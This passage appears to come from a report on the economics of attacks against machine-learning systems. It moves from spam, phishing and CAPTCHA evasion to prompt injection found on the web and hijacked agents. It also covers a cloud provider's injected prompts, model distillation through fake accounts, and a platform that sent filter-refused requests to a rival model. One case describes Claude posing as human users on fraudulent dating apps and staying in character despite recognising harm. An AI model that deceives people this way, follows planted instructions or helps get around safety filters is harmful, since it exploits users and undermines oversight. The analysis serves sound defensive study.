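But filters have to improve where the buyers are. In Kanich and colleagues' test accounts, Gmail let only 0.00683 percent of the pharmacy messages into the inbox. If every provider had filtered that well, about 23,700 of the 348 million messages would have reached an inbox, and 44 percent of the people who received one would have had to click to produce 10,522 visits. Far fewer people than that click on spam, so most of the visitors must have had weaker filters or looked in their junk folders. Kanich and colleagues also found a large number of small mail domains, with many users between them, that seemed to have no effective protection. In 2008, getting ordinary filters to the people who had none would have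 reduced Storm's sales far more than improving the best filter, which would have had very little effect.

These figures rest on 28 attempted purchases. With so few, the true revenue could be from about $5 to $11 per million messages, and some of the buyers' cards might have failed. Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their rates to other kinds of spam. For example, if one message in 12.4 million led to a $10,000 fraud instead of a $98 order, revenue would be about $800 per million, and even a sender who paid the full $80 would make a large profit.

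### The cost to everyone else

Spammers earn little compared with the costs they impose. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) put the worldwide revenue of spammers and the merchants they advertise at about $200 million a year. They estimate that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, or about $100 for every dollar of that revenue. The true ratio is higher, because the revenue figure is worldwide while the cost figure covers only the United States. Their cost estimate is also lower than the $50 billion that other writers often cited at the time.

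Surprisingly little money was enough to keep spammers coming. Because spam costs society far more than spammers earn from it, society could sensibly spend much more than those earnings on stopping it. But no single provider has a reason to do so, since each bears only a small part of the $20 billion cost.

Rao and Reiley add that spam would have cost much more if firms had not already invested in anti-spam technology. The losses that remain after thirty years of filtering are therefore poor evidence of how large losses would be without it, or of how valuable the research has been.

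### Cutting off the payments

Many spammers advertised on commission for *affiliate programs*, businesses that ran online shops, took the payments and shipped the goods. A program typically paid a spammer 40 percent of each pharmacy sale. Nearly all the money came from payment cards, and a shop could accept cards only through a bank willing to have it as a customer.

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes a study from the previous year in which the same group bought goods from spam-advertised shops and traced the payments. Three banks had handled the payments for the sites advertised in more than 95 percent of the spam. A spammer could replace a lost web address in minutes for a few dollars, but an affiliate program that lost its bank might need weeks to find another. It could also lose hundreds of thousands of dollars, because banks commonly hold back 10 percent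 of a high-risk merchant's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines.

In 2011 Visa tightened its rules for online pharmacies and raised the fines for banks that broke them. That November, brand owners began filing targeted complaints. An investigator would buy a counterfeit product for a few tens of dollars, identify the bank from the payment record, and complain to the card network, which could then penalise the bank. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programs for two years and attempted 676 purchases, of which 429 went through. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The table compares what followed these disappearances with what followed when accounts disappeared for other reasons.

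| After the account disappeared | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| The program used another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| The program moved to a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly drove programs to a new bank. The share that stopped selling was almost the same with complaints as without, at least during the study. After a complaint, purchases stopped succeeding for 6 of 16 counterfeit software accounts but only 4 of 32 pharmacy accounts.

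Those numbers are too small to prove much by themselves, but the sellers' messages support them. One large software company had targeted every program that sold its products and every new account those programs opened. In late November 2011, one program told its spammers that it was closing while it looked for another bank. A participant in a Russian-language forum predicted the end of the trade, and a week later wrote that all the counterfeit software programs had closed. Two had in fact survived by dropping that company's products, which left the company with no grounds for complaint.

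The pharmacy trade was larger and more profitable, and nobody pursued it as thoroughly. Its programs found ways to keep operating, though most of these reduced their sales. Some programs replaced brand-name drugs with generic equivalents that fewer customers recognised. Others disguised what they were selling. Every card sale carries a code for the type of goods, and in 2010 nearly 90 percent of pharmacy sales had the correct code. By the last two months of the study, about 70 percent had an incorrect one, such as the code for cosmetics or groceries.

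Programs also tried to detect the investigators. They telephoned new customers, checked their internet addresses, and refused cards from banks that had issued cards to test buyers. Some asked for a scan of the customer's driving licence, and one asked for a prescription. The sellers were now running a filter that the investigators disguised themselves to get past, and the sellers lost sales when it rejected real customers. After one program began asking new customers for photo identification, a spammer complained that only about 10 percent of his orders were going through.

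This second contest continued. In a talk in January 2016, McCoy described payment processors that specialised in counterfeit shops and shared blacklists of suspected test buyers. The International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition (IACC), a trade group, has run a system for reporting such shops since January 2012. According to its undated summary, IACC's *RogueBlock*, the programme has closed more than 5,000 merchant accounts and affected more than 200,000 websites. That is about 40 websites per account, which helps explain why investigators targeted the accounts. The figures don't show how many sellers opened new accounts.

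Sellers who lose card payments can turn to other methods, but their customers may not follow. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, studied the leaked database of VDOS, a service that flooded websites with traffic for a fee. When researchers and police disrupted such services' access to PayPal, VDOS replaced regulated payments with Bitcoin, but customers who had paid by regulated methods were unlikely to switch. The software sellers who tried PayPal and Bitcoin had no success.

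These measures made each delivered message worth less to the sender, without making any filter more accurate. Lowering that value is the other way to make a calculating attacker give up.

### The price of a solved puzzle

Spammers need to open accounts before they can send mail from ordinary webmail services, and many websites use CAPTCHA puzzles to keep programs from opening them. Spammers got around the puzzles by paying people to solve them. In 2010 Marti Motoyama and colleagues found firms that used workers in low-wage countries and sold solutions for as little as $1 per thousand.

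At that price, getting past one puzzle cost a tenth of a cent. If messages from a new account earned as much as Storm's pharmacy messages did, a spammer who kept half the revenue would recover that cost after about 250 messages. The puzzle no longer kept him out, but it still made some schemes unprofitable. Opening a million accounts would cost $1,000, which would discourage schemes that make less than a tenth of a cent per account.

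Software later took over much of the work. In 2014 Google reported that a program could read its hardest distorted text with 99.8 percent accuracy, and the company began to rely more on how visitors behaved on a site. Progress in machine learning helped the attackers here, because the defence depended on programs being worse than people at reading.

### Cheap tricks on phishing pages

A *phishing* page imitates the website of a bank or other company to collect visitors' passwords. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) asked how the people who make such pages get past image classifiers. The title refers to researchers' usual method of attacking a model, which is to calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output.

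They examined a commercial detector's records for July 2022, looking only at pages that imitated the 40 most popular targets. Out of hundreds of thousands of pages, the detector had marked 9,174 as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these, until they had found 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. Most of the others were unlike anything in the detector's training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

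The evasive pages used simple tricks. The phishers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. They left out the company's name on 16 pages and the logo on 13. The counts for all the tricks add up to 147, so some pages combined more than one. Many of the tricks stop software from reading text in a picture, as the noise in image spam was meant to do more than fifteen years earlier.

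Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that phishers choose low-effort methods that work and have little reason to calculate anything. They admit that they cannot prove this from the pages alone, since a page does not show how it was made. The sample also contains only pages that the detector was uncertain about, so the analysts would never have seen an attack that made the detector confident a page was harmless. The study therefore shows that low-effort tricks were common among the uncertain cases, but not that sophisticated attacks were rare.

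Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point about malware in a discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote. In his view, the expensive part is building a tool that can produce many different attacks with no common feature that would reveal them, rather than finding a change that fools a model. He also asked why his company should prioritize such attacks when many attacks of more common kinds already got through.

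How much effort an attack takes depends on whether one counts queries or time. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors while keeping their appearance. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winning team of two used only 320 queries but made its last submission on day 42. The third-placed contestant worked alone, used 608 queries and had finished by day 12. The fourth team used 9,982, probably by automating most of the work. Since the winners waited to see how their rivals did, 42 days overstates their labour. Still, a criminal who pays for time would probably prefer the third or fourth team's approach, unless so many queries would get him caught.

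Facebook's defence against spam has four layers. The first three look for automated activity, for fake or stolen accounts, and for behaviour unlike that of ordinary users, and the last is a classifier that examines a post's content. Spammers have to get past all four, and improving their wording only helps with the last. A program that sends thousands of test posts is likely to fail at the first layer. Facebook may respond by deleting the post, banning the account, showing a puzzle or doing nothing for a while, so spammers often can't tell which layer caught them or what they should change.

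The same structure gives attackers ways to avoid the model. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an attack on the step that resizes a picture before a classifier sees it. Resizing turns the picture into a different one, which the classifier labels correctly, so a more robust classifier would not help.

Research had concentrated on images. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63 percent ran their tests on images, while 5 percent dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusions. About a quarter did not mention costs, and only a fifth experimented on real machine learning systems.

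Phishers use cheap tricks because they still work. If a designer blocked them all, phishers might turn to the attacks that researchers study. In 2022 a calculated attack took an expert's time, but AI agents can now do much of that work. The argument that attackers choose the cheapest method still holds, but the cheapest method may have changed since 2022.

### Escalation and settlement

Spammers' methods became far more elaborate between the first misspellings and the botnets of 2008, but revenue limited their spending. Sellers who together take in $200 million a year cannot keep spending more than that to beat filters, however good the filters become. Spam settled into a state where large providers stop almost all of it, and spammers live on what gets through and on poorly protected mailboxes. The remaining loss is small for the owner of a well-protected mailbox, but it came to billions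 of dollars across a whole country.

Counterfeit software was the only trade that came close to ending, and that happened because sellers lost their banks. Even there, the result depended on a company willing to challenge every new account, and McCoy and colleagues stopped watching within a year of the first complaints. The pharmacies kept selling, but at a higher cost. CAPTCHA designers kept up their contest with attackers by changing what they measured. In all three cases, a designer working only on a better classifier would have missed the most important change.

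The evidence is old and covers only a few parts of the market. The revenue figures date from 2008 and 2012 and mainly concern pills, which people bought knowingly. Fraud can earn much more from each victim, so it can stay profitable despite filters that would put a pill seller out of business. It may also be harder to stop through the banks, because investigators can't place test orders when nothing is for sale.

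## Recorded attacks on deployed language models and agents

Language models have been in wide public use for about four years, so the record of attacks on them is patchy and much shorter than the record for spam. Researchers and large platforms scan the web for planted instructions and count them in a known sample, but these scans measure attempts rather than victims and miss anything attackers send privately. Companies that build models publish threat reports about abuse of their own services. They can observe accounts, payments and failed attempts that outsiders cannot, but they choose which cases to publish and may benefit from publishing them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), for example, presents its findings as a reason to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. News stories describe single incidents in more detail, but journalists prefer unusual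 incidents, and many of their sources work for security firms that sell protection against such attacks.

### Planted instructions on the web

The most detailed measurement of prompt injection outside the laboratory is *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, by Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026). They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and reviewed the matches by hand, because tutorials and news articles contain the same phrases. Of the 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections. These were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

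Two search engines for internet-connected machines supplied another 3,312 injections. The table sorts the combined 15,387 by purpose. Some had more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Pages | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 7,311 | 1,864 |
| Forbid the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 3,358 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 2,356 | 245 |
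| Override the AI's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 1,460 | 121 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | 10 |

Site operators wrote 81 percent of the Common Crawl injections, and the most common targets were programs that collect web text. Many of these operators therefore look more like publishers trying to keep AI companies away from their pages than attackers. At most 170 injections, or about 1 percent of the total, tried to steal data or make an agent run a destructive command, such as deleting a database. Most injections also took little effort to write, since 54 templates account for 95 percent of them.

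Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the injections worked by picking 100 at random and having 13 models summarise the pages that contained them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 percent. Small open models did so in 4.2 percent of runs and commercial models in 0.6 percent (5 of 800). Models complied most often when they received a page as plain text, which removes the signs that somebody had hidden the instruction from human readers. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

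These rates apply only to summaries. An agent that can send email or make payments might resist injections better or do far more damage, depending on its design. Some of the low rates are misleading because the longest page formats overloaded some models, which produced no usable summary. A 0.6 percent response rate is very high by the standards of spam, but most of these injections would make no money even if they worked.

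Many injections stay on web pages for a long time. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66 percent already contained an injection then. That figure leaves out injections removed before October 2025, so it overstates how long a typical one survives. When the researchers revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in the body of a page were gone.

Google scanned several monthly versions of the same archive and found that malicious injections increased by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no counts, so the absolute increase is unknown. It found few attempts at data theft, and the one example it published was a site owner's experiment. Attackers did not seem to be using the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

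Neither scan covered email, private documents or most social media. An attacker who wanted to steal the contents of a company's mailbox would probably send the injection by email, so a web archive is a poor place to look for targeted theft. A website can also show an injection only to AI agents and serve ordinary text to all other visitors, including the archive's crawler.

### Hijacked agents

Researchers have hijacked live products many times. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested documents that cause an assistant to store a false memory, which can then influence later conversations. The researchers tried 25 attacks on each company's public website, all of which had already worked in their own test system. They succeeded 24 times against ChatGPT, 24 against Claude, 22 against Kimi and 16 against Gemini. These results show that the weakness existed in products people were using, but they don't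 measure how often a new attack would succeed, because every attack had been selected for having worked before. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026.

There is much less evidence of criminals doing the same. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, lists prompt injection of two AI tools, LiteLLM and OpenClaw, among the methods of opportunistic criminals, but it does not give the number of victims. Underhill's trade press article *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* reported in August 2026 that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents, but this is a lead rather than a measurement. None of these accounts estimates the money lost through prompt injection.

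The same criminals had easier ways to profit from AI systems. Anthropic reports that affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment for not publishing it, stole API keys during their break-ins. These keys are codes that let a company's programs use a paid AI service. The affiliates used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. They did not have to fool a model to get the key, and its owner presumably paid for the computing.

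### Text planted to win recommendations

Companies that want an assistant to recommend them have a clearer commercial motive than most people who write injections. Of the 1,521 promotional injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, 1,040 promoted a product or other content and 502 were demands for a positive review. Another 542 were instructions to cite a particular page as an authority, nearly all of them on a single site. Another 48 promoted job candidates to software that screens applications.

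Someone may already be selling this kind of manipulation. Google found one elaborate injection that seemed to come from an automated tool for *search engine optimisation*, which aims to make websites rank higher in search results. A line of hidden text costs almost nothing to add, and one tool can add it to every page of every customer's site. A company that plants such text also runs less legal risk than a thief does. But neither study measured whether the text increased sales, so it is unclear whether customers of such a tool benefit.

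### A cloud provider that sent injections to its customers' agents

In one of the most recent incidents, a large company used prompt injection as a defence. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a developer using an AI agent to run ordinary queries through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. After about an hour, some queries began to return English text addressed to the agent. The text contained a request for the computer's login name, the developer's email address, the agent's task and operating instructions, and other details that the queries did not need.

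The developer supplied nothing and investigated where the text came from. The connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's servers, and the text also appeared when he used a different program, as long as that program identified itself exactly as the official tool did. He ran these checks only on his own machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. But on December 2, 2026 the company confirmed that it had sent the text. It said that frequent requests from an agent had triggered a measure against automated abuse, and that it would stop returning such measures as prompts.

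The Hacker News found no evidence that any agent had handed over the data, and the company did not say whether it had received any. The company's explanation is also incomplete, because a single request from the tool was enough to bring the text back. It is too early to know whether the fix will last. The incident suggests that a designer can't make an agent safe just by restricting it to trusted sources, since these instructions came from the provider's own servers.

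### Copying models through fake accounts

Model extraction has left much more evidence of organised and persistent attackers. The usual method is *distillation*, training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic calls it illicit when a competitor does it secretly, on a large scale and without permission, usually through fake accounts. Anthropic has published two sets of figures for Chinese companies that it says copied its Claude models this way.

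| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu | | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

The second set is far larger, but Anthropic improved its detection between the two reports, so part of the increase may be traffic it would have missed before.

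In a June letter to US senators, Anthropic said that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts to run nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, Anthropic had counted 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Either the campaign ran close to its peak for most of the weeks after the letter, or the first count missed many of the exchanges.

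Alibaba wanted Claude's reasoning, the working a model produces before it answers, because reasoning is especially useful for training. Anthropic says Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning, and used the results to help train three versions of Qwen. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

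Moonshot and DeepSeek got around a defence in which Anthropic had replaced the raw reasoning it sent customers with a coded reference to it. They saved these references and, in a new session, got Claude to turn them back into text. Anthropic has since limited what new accounts can change in the conversation leading up to Claude's reasoning. In another case, a lab that Anthropic doesn't name tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting reasoning. Most failed, and the lab built a larger campaign on the techniques that worked. Spammers did much the same when they tested variants against a filter before a mailing.

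Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was copying an older one, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model. An attacker who has already set up the accounts and software to copy one model can therefore switch to its successor with little extra work.

Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. OpenAI and Google have made similar accusations, but they also compete with the Chinese companies and so share Anthropic's interest. TechInformed reports that OpenAI sent a memo to a congressional committee on February 12, 2026, accusing DeepSeek of hiding its extraction behind third-party services, and that Google says it has disrupted attempts to extract Gemini. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, former head of a research institute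 at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a widely used technique and sees the accusations as an attempt to hold China back. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment. Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime as well.

The dispute is mostly about whether the copying was wrong and how much the copiers gained from it. Neither side has published a figure for the money involved. But if Anthropic's account is right, seven companies invested in accounts and software, and several changed methods when Anthropic blocked them. They would hardly have continued for months if the answers had been worth less than they cost. This is the strongest sign in the record that some attackers persist because they benefit from attacking, although the benefit here is better products instead of cash.

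### The trade in access

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the copiers mostly went through resellers. The resellers open accounts with false identities, stolen cards or stolen keys and pass their customers' requests on to American models. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed extraction requests with those of ordinary customers, which made the extraction harder to detect. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

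Some resellers also earn money twice from the same request by recording their customers' conversations and selling the transcripts to AI companies for training. Anthropic says that SenseTime used transcripts bought this way. It also says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered only American models.

*Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that the security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services between July and November 2026. Each contained traceable web links and login details planted as bait. Outsiders later opened the links and used the login details. Dragos blames hacked providers, unauthorised access by companies that resell computing, and careless handling of data. Dragos sells security services, so its findings need confirmation, but sending a password through a reseller is clearly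 risky.

Some sellers also offer a way around safety filters. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus spread more easily. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developer knew the filters were discouraging customers and added a feature that sent any request Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts that month. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic says it is still banning accounts linked to the platform.

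Other attackers got past the guardrails without a special method. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as human users, though the studio told customers that everyone was real. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 fake personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real people, who had to pay for more messages when their allowance ran out. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, even in some where a user described a serious illness and the model's reasoning recognised the harm. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not estimate how much the customers lost.

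These cases show a working market in unauthorised access. It has suppliers and repeat customers, and the transcripts are a second product. The cases are weaker evidence of a market in jailbreaks, because most buyers wanted a model they could not otherwise use and only some wanted forbidden answers.

### How designers respond

Anthropic defends against extraction in several ways. It filters for requests that resemble extraction, and its investigators try to trace accounts to the organisation behind them so that they can ban the whole group at once. Suspicious customers may have to prove their identity. Claude also summarises its reasoning before it responds so that a stolen transcript is less useful for training, much as the card networks made spam less profitable by cutting off spammers' banks.

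Anthropic also limits public access to its models. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that send some risky requests to a weaker model. It has not released its Mythos models to the general public, and it reports no attempts to extract them.

There is some evidence that safeguards deter attackers. Anthropic says that Zhipu wanted to copy the hacking skills of leading American models and began with Fable, Anthropic's newest product, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker. The attack therefore moved to other products, much as British card fraud moved abroad. Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed this account, which makes Fable look good.

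Filters can reduce harm by pushing users towards weaker models. In another case, a researcher studying dangerous strains of bird flu used only two of Anthropic's weakest models, because filters on the stronger ones would have blocked the work. Anthropic judged that the models' help was mainly clerical. But it deliberately allows research on new toxins that might become either medicines or weapons, and it concedes that filters cannot reliably detect which the user intends. It now thinks it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users.

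Designers mostly respond to prompt injection by retraining their models and testing them again. The best public comparison across companies is still Gray Swan's contest, where between 0.5 and 8.5 percent of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Dziemian and colleagues, who included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, reported the results. In Google DeepMind's tests with automated attackers, Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks much better than older Gemini models, but attacks still succeeded on a third of tasks. None of these figures measures how often criminals succeed against real customers.

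There is also little independent evidence of how well defences work in deployed systems. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 studies of language models offered as services and found that researchers had tested defences on live commercial services less than half as often as attacks.

Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a similar view from Ariel Fogel, a contributor to OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. Fogel explains that a model receives its designer's instructions, the user's request and any web page it reads as one sequence of text, with no reliable way to give some parts more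 authority than others. He wants designers to limit what a hijacked agent can do and to stop it quickly. Fogel works for a company that sells AI security, so he has an interest in describing the problem as unsolved, but Google would gain from being able to say that its assistant was safe.

Badly chosen limits on an agent can also backfire. Fogel describes attacks in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it let the agent run everything the attack required.

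### Whose costs have fallen

AI has made several of these attacks easier. SenseTime used Claude to write the software for copying Claude. The developer of the biology platform had Claude write much of the code that sent refused requests to other models, and described the job as a fix for excessive refusals. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware and to rebuild the malware until it escaped detection. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted work back onto defenders, "at least in theory", because an attacker can now get past a new detection rule faster than defenders can write one. However, it has described only one group that works this way, and that group was attacking ordinary security products, which rely only partly on machine learning.

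Language models have also reduced defenders' work. In Khodayari and colleagues' trials, commercial models pointed out the injection in 25 percent of runs without being asked to look for one, compared with 5 percent for small open models. Google had Gemini sort the suspicious pages in its scan before people reviewed them, whereas Khodayari and colleagues sorted theirs by hand. They found it too expensive to run a learned detector on all 1.2 billion pages, so they searched for fixed phrases first. A company whose agents read millions of pages has the same problem, because it must pay to check every page while an attacker pays only for the pages he plants.

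Google expects injections to become more numerous and sophisticated, partly because attacks are getting cheaper and partly because more capable agents are worth more to hijackers. In the discovery race, these two effects multiply. If hijacking an agent became twice as valuable and half as expensive, the product of the designer's discovery and repair rates would have to quadruple to deter the same attacker.

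## What organisations say and do about attacks on their models

A designer who weighs the cost of deterrence only against their own losses will ignore harm to everybody else. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson (2001) argued that such incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical failings do. The retrospective *Security Economics* notes that people often date the economics of computer security from that paper.

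### Why a firm may rationally spend too little

Anderson begins with fraud at cash machines. If a customer disputed a withdrawal, an American bank had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer, which was almost impossible to meet. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

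A company that sells an AI assistant for reading email could be in the same position as the careless banks. Suppose hijacked assistants would do $1 million of damage a year. The company would lose $100,000 of that in refunds and cancelled subscriptions, and its customers and the people they write to would bear the rest. A safer design that prevented all the damage would cost the company $300,000 a year. Society would be $700,000 better off with it, but the company would be $200,000 worse off.

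The company could recover the money by charging more if customers could recognise a safer assistant. Anderson explains the difficulty with the economist George Akerlof's example of used cars. Half the cars on a market are worth $3,000 and half $1,000, but only the sellers know which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000, so the owners of good cars refuse to sell, and the price falls to $1,000. Someone choosing between two assistants has the same problem, because both may summarise mail equally well until somebody attacks them. An advertised low attack success rate doesn't help much if it comes from a static test.

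Hardening the assistant also takes time, and a rival may release its own first. Customers who have connected their mailboxes and calendars to the rival's assistant will find switching inconvenient. Anderson says that in such markets it is rational for a company to think "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

### What practitioners said before agents spread

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed a machine learning developer and someone responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. All 28 said that AI security mattered to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it and only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones (the paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28). Ten of the organisations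 were cybersecurity firms, so a typical business probably knew even less about such attacks.

Many security analysts surveyed by Siva Kumar and colleagues assumed that the popular machine learning libraries already resisted attack. One respondent expected the company's cloud provider to supply robust models. When asked which attack would do the most harm, ten organisations chose poisoning and only two chose evasion with altered inputs. The researchers suspect that respondents were thinking of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to write racist messages in 2016.

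*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports on an anonymous questionnaire that asked 139 practitioners about attacks they had experienced. Of these, 24 (17 percent) said that somebody had got around one of their AI systems. Only five of these 24 described something that the researchers counted as an attack on machine learning. The others described data breaches, stolen computing power and other ordinary security problems, or gave too little detail to classify.

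Two of the five reports concerned image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused these on purpose. The third was a vague account of retrained systems giving false outputs. In the fourth, job seekers had spammed a recruitment system to learn what worked. In the fifth, workers who labelled training data feared that automation would replace them, so they stalled or sabotaged the labelling. The people in the last two cases had a clear economic motive, but they wanted to get or keep a job, whereas the argument about money is usually about criminal trade.

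Respondents often gave specific reasons for not worrying. Asked about poisoning, 14 said that outsiders could not reach their training data, and eight doubted that anyone would want to attack. People who had experienced or expected a circumvention reported more protective measures, such as incident response plans, which fits the pattern of reactive defence.

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, studied why so few practitioners adopted defences. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited through the freelancing site Upwork, for about 80 minutes each. Nearly half did not know about adversarial machine learning. Only one had put a defence in place, and none monitored their models for attacks.

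Some participants misunderstood their own exposure to attacks. One, whose company let outsiders query its models, believed that an evasion attack would require access to the company's internal systems. Others did not think that security was their job, and their employers had seldom assigned it to anyone else. Projects were also short. A defence contractor said that adequate protection would take three or four specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. Another participant said that a bank would not accept a less accurate model because it would lose money.

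Clients had considerable influence over what practitioners learned. One participant had taken privacy courses to convince large clients that the company cared about privacy. Security can also sell when buyers know what to demand, but these buyers hardly ever asked about attacks on models, and Mink and colleagues knew of no certificate in the subject that clients could have asked for.

Mink and colleagues acknowledge that freelancers on one website may not be typical of the profession. Several participants also built models that forecast sales, property prices or deliveries. Few outsiders would gain much by fooling these models, so leaving them undefended may have been sensible.

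### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

There are still few good surveys of how organisations protect language models and agents. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 people who monitor organisations for security threats, and compares six earlier studies of AI tools in that work. Only two of the six covered generative AI, each at a single organisation.

The best official figures come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which questioned businesses between August and December 2025. It found that 31 percent were using, adopting or considering AI. Of that group, 24 percent had security practices for managing its risks, or about 7 percent of all businesses. The trade association techUK points out that almost half of the businesses said AI was not currently relevant to them. Some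 of the businesses without security practices were only considering AI, so the figures don't show how many AI systems in use lack protection.

Economist Enterprise, supported by the data-security company Rubrik, surveyed more than 800 business decision-makers whose organisations run AI agents. According to an announcement carried by AAP, an Australian news agency, 98 percent of the organisations had experienced a disruptive incident involving an agent. In DSIT's survey, 43 percent of businesses reported a security breach or attack of any kind in the previous year. The two figures measure different things, since an agent can cause disruption by making a mistake without being attacked. Rubrik also benefits if firms believe such incidents are inevitable.

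Academic work has not filled the gap. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. It reports that a background in security was associated with concern about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning was not. With so few people, this contrast is fragile. The probability of seeing such a strong link by chance was 3.5 percent for work experience in security and 5.6 percent for machine learning, and the study counted only results below 5 percent.

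### Attacks that never reach a survey

DSIT warns that its survey counts only attacks that organisations identified and were willing to report. Attacks on models are hard to identify. None of Mink and colleagues' participants monitored for attacks, so they could have missed an attack that did not visibly damage performance. The expert workshop behind *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* noted that detecting some attacks takes machine learning expertise that many security teams lack.

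A firm that notices an attack has little reason to announce it. The workshop's participants said that organisations rarely share such information, even with their suppliers or peers, and have no trusted forum for doing so. Companies also keep much of their testing secret, according to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), which draws on 22 interviews with practitioners.

Self-reports can also overcount attacks. If the two doubtful vehicle cases in Grosse and colleagues' survey were accidents, the share of respondents describing an attack on machine learning falls from 3.6 percent to about 2 percent. If respondents noticed only one attack in ten, the true share could be above 20 percent. We can't tell from the survey which figure is closer to the truth, and the people who chose to answer may not have been typical.

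### The case that most businesses need little robustness

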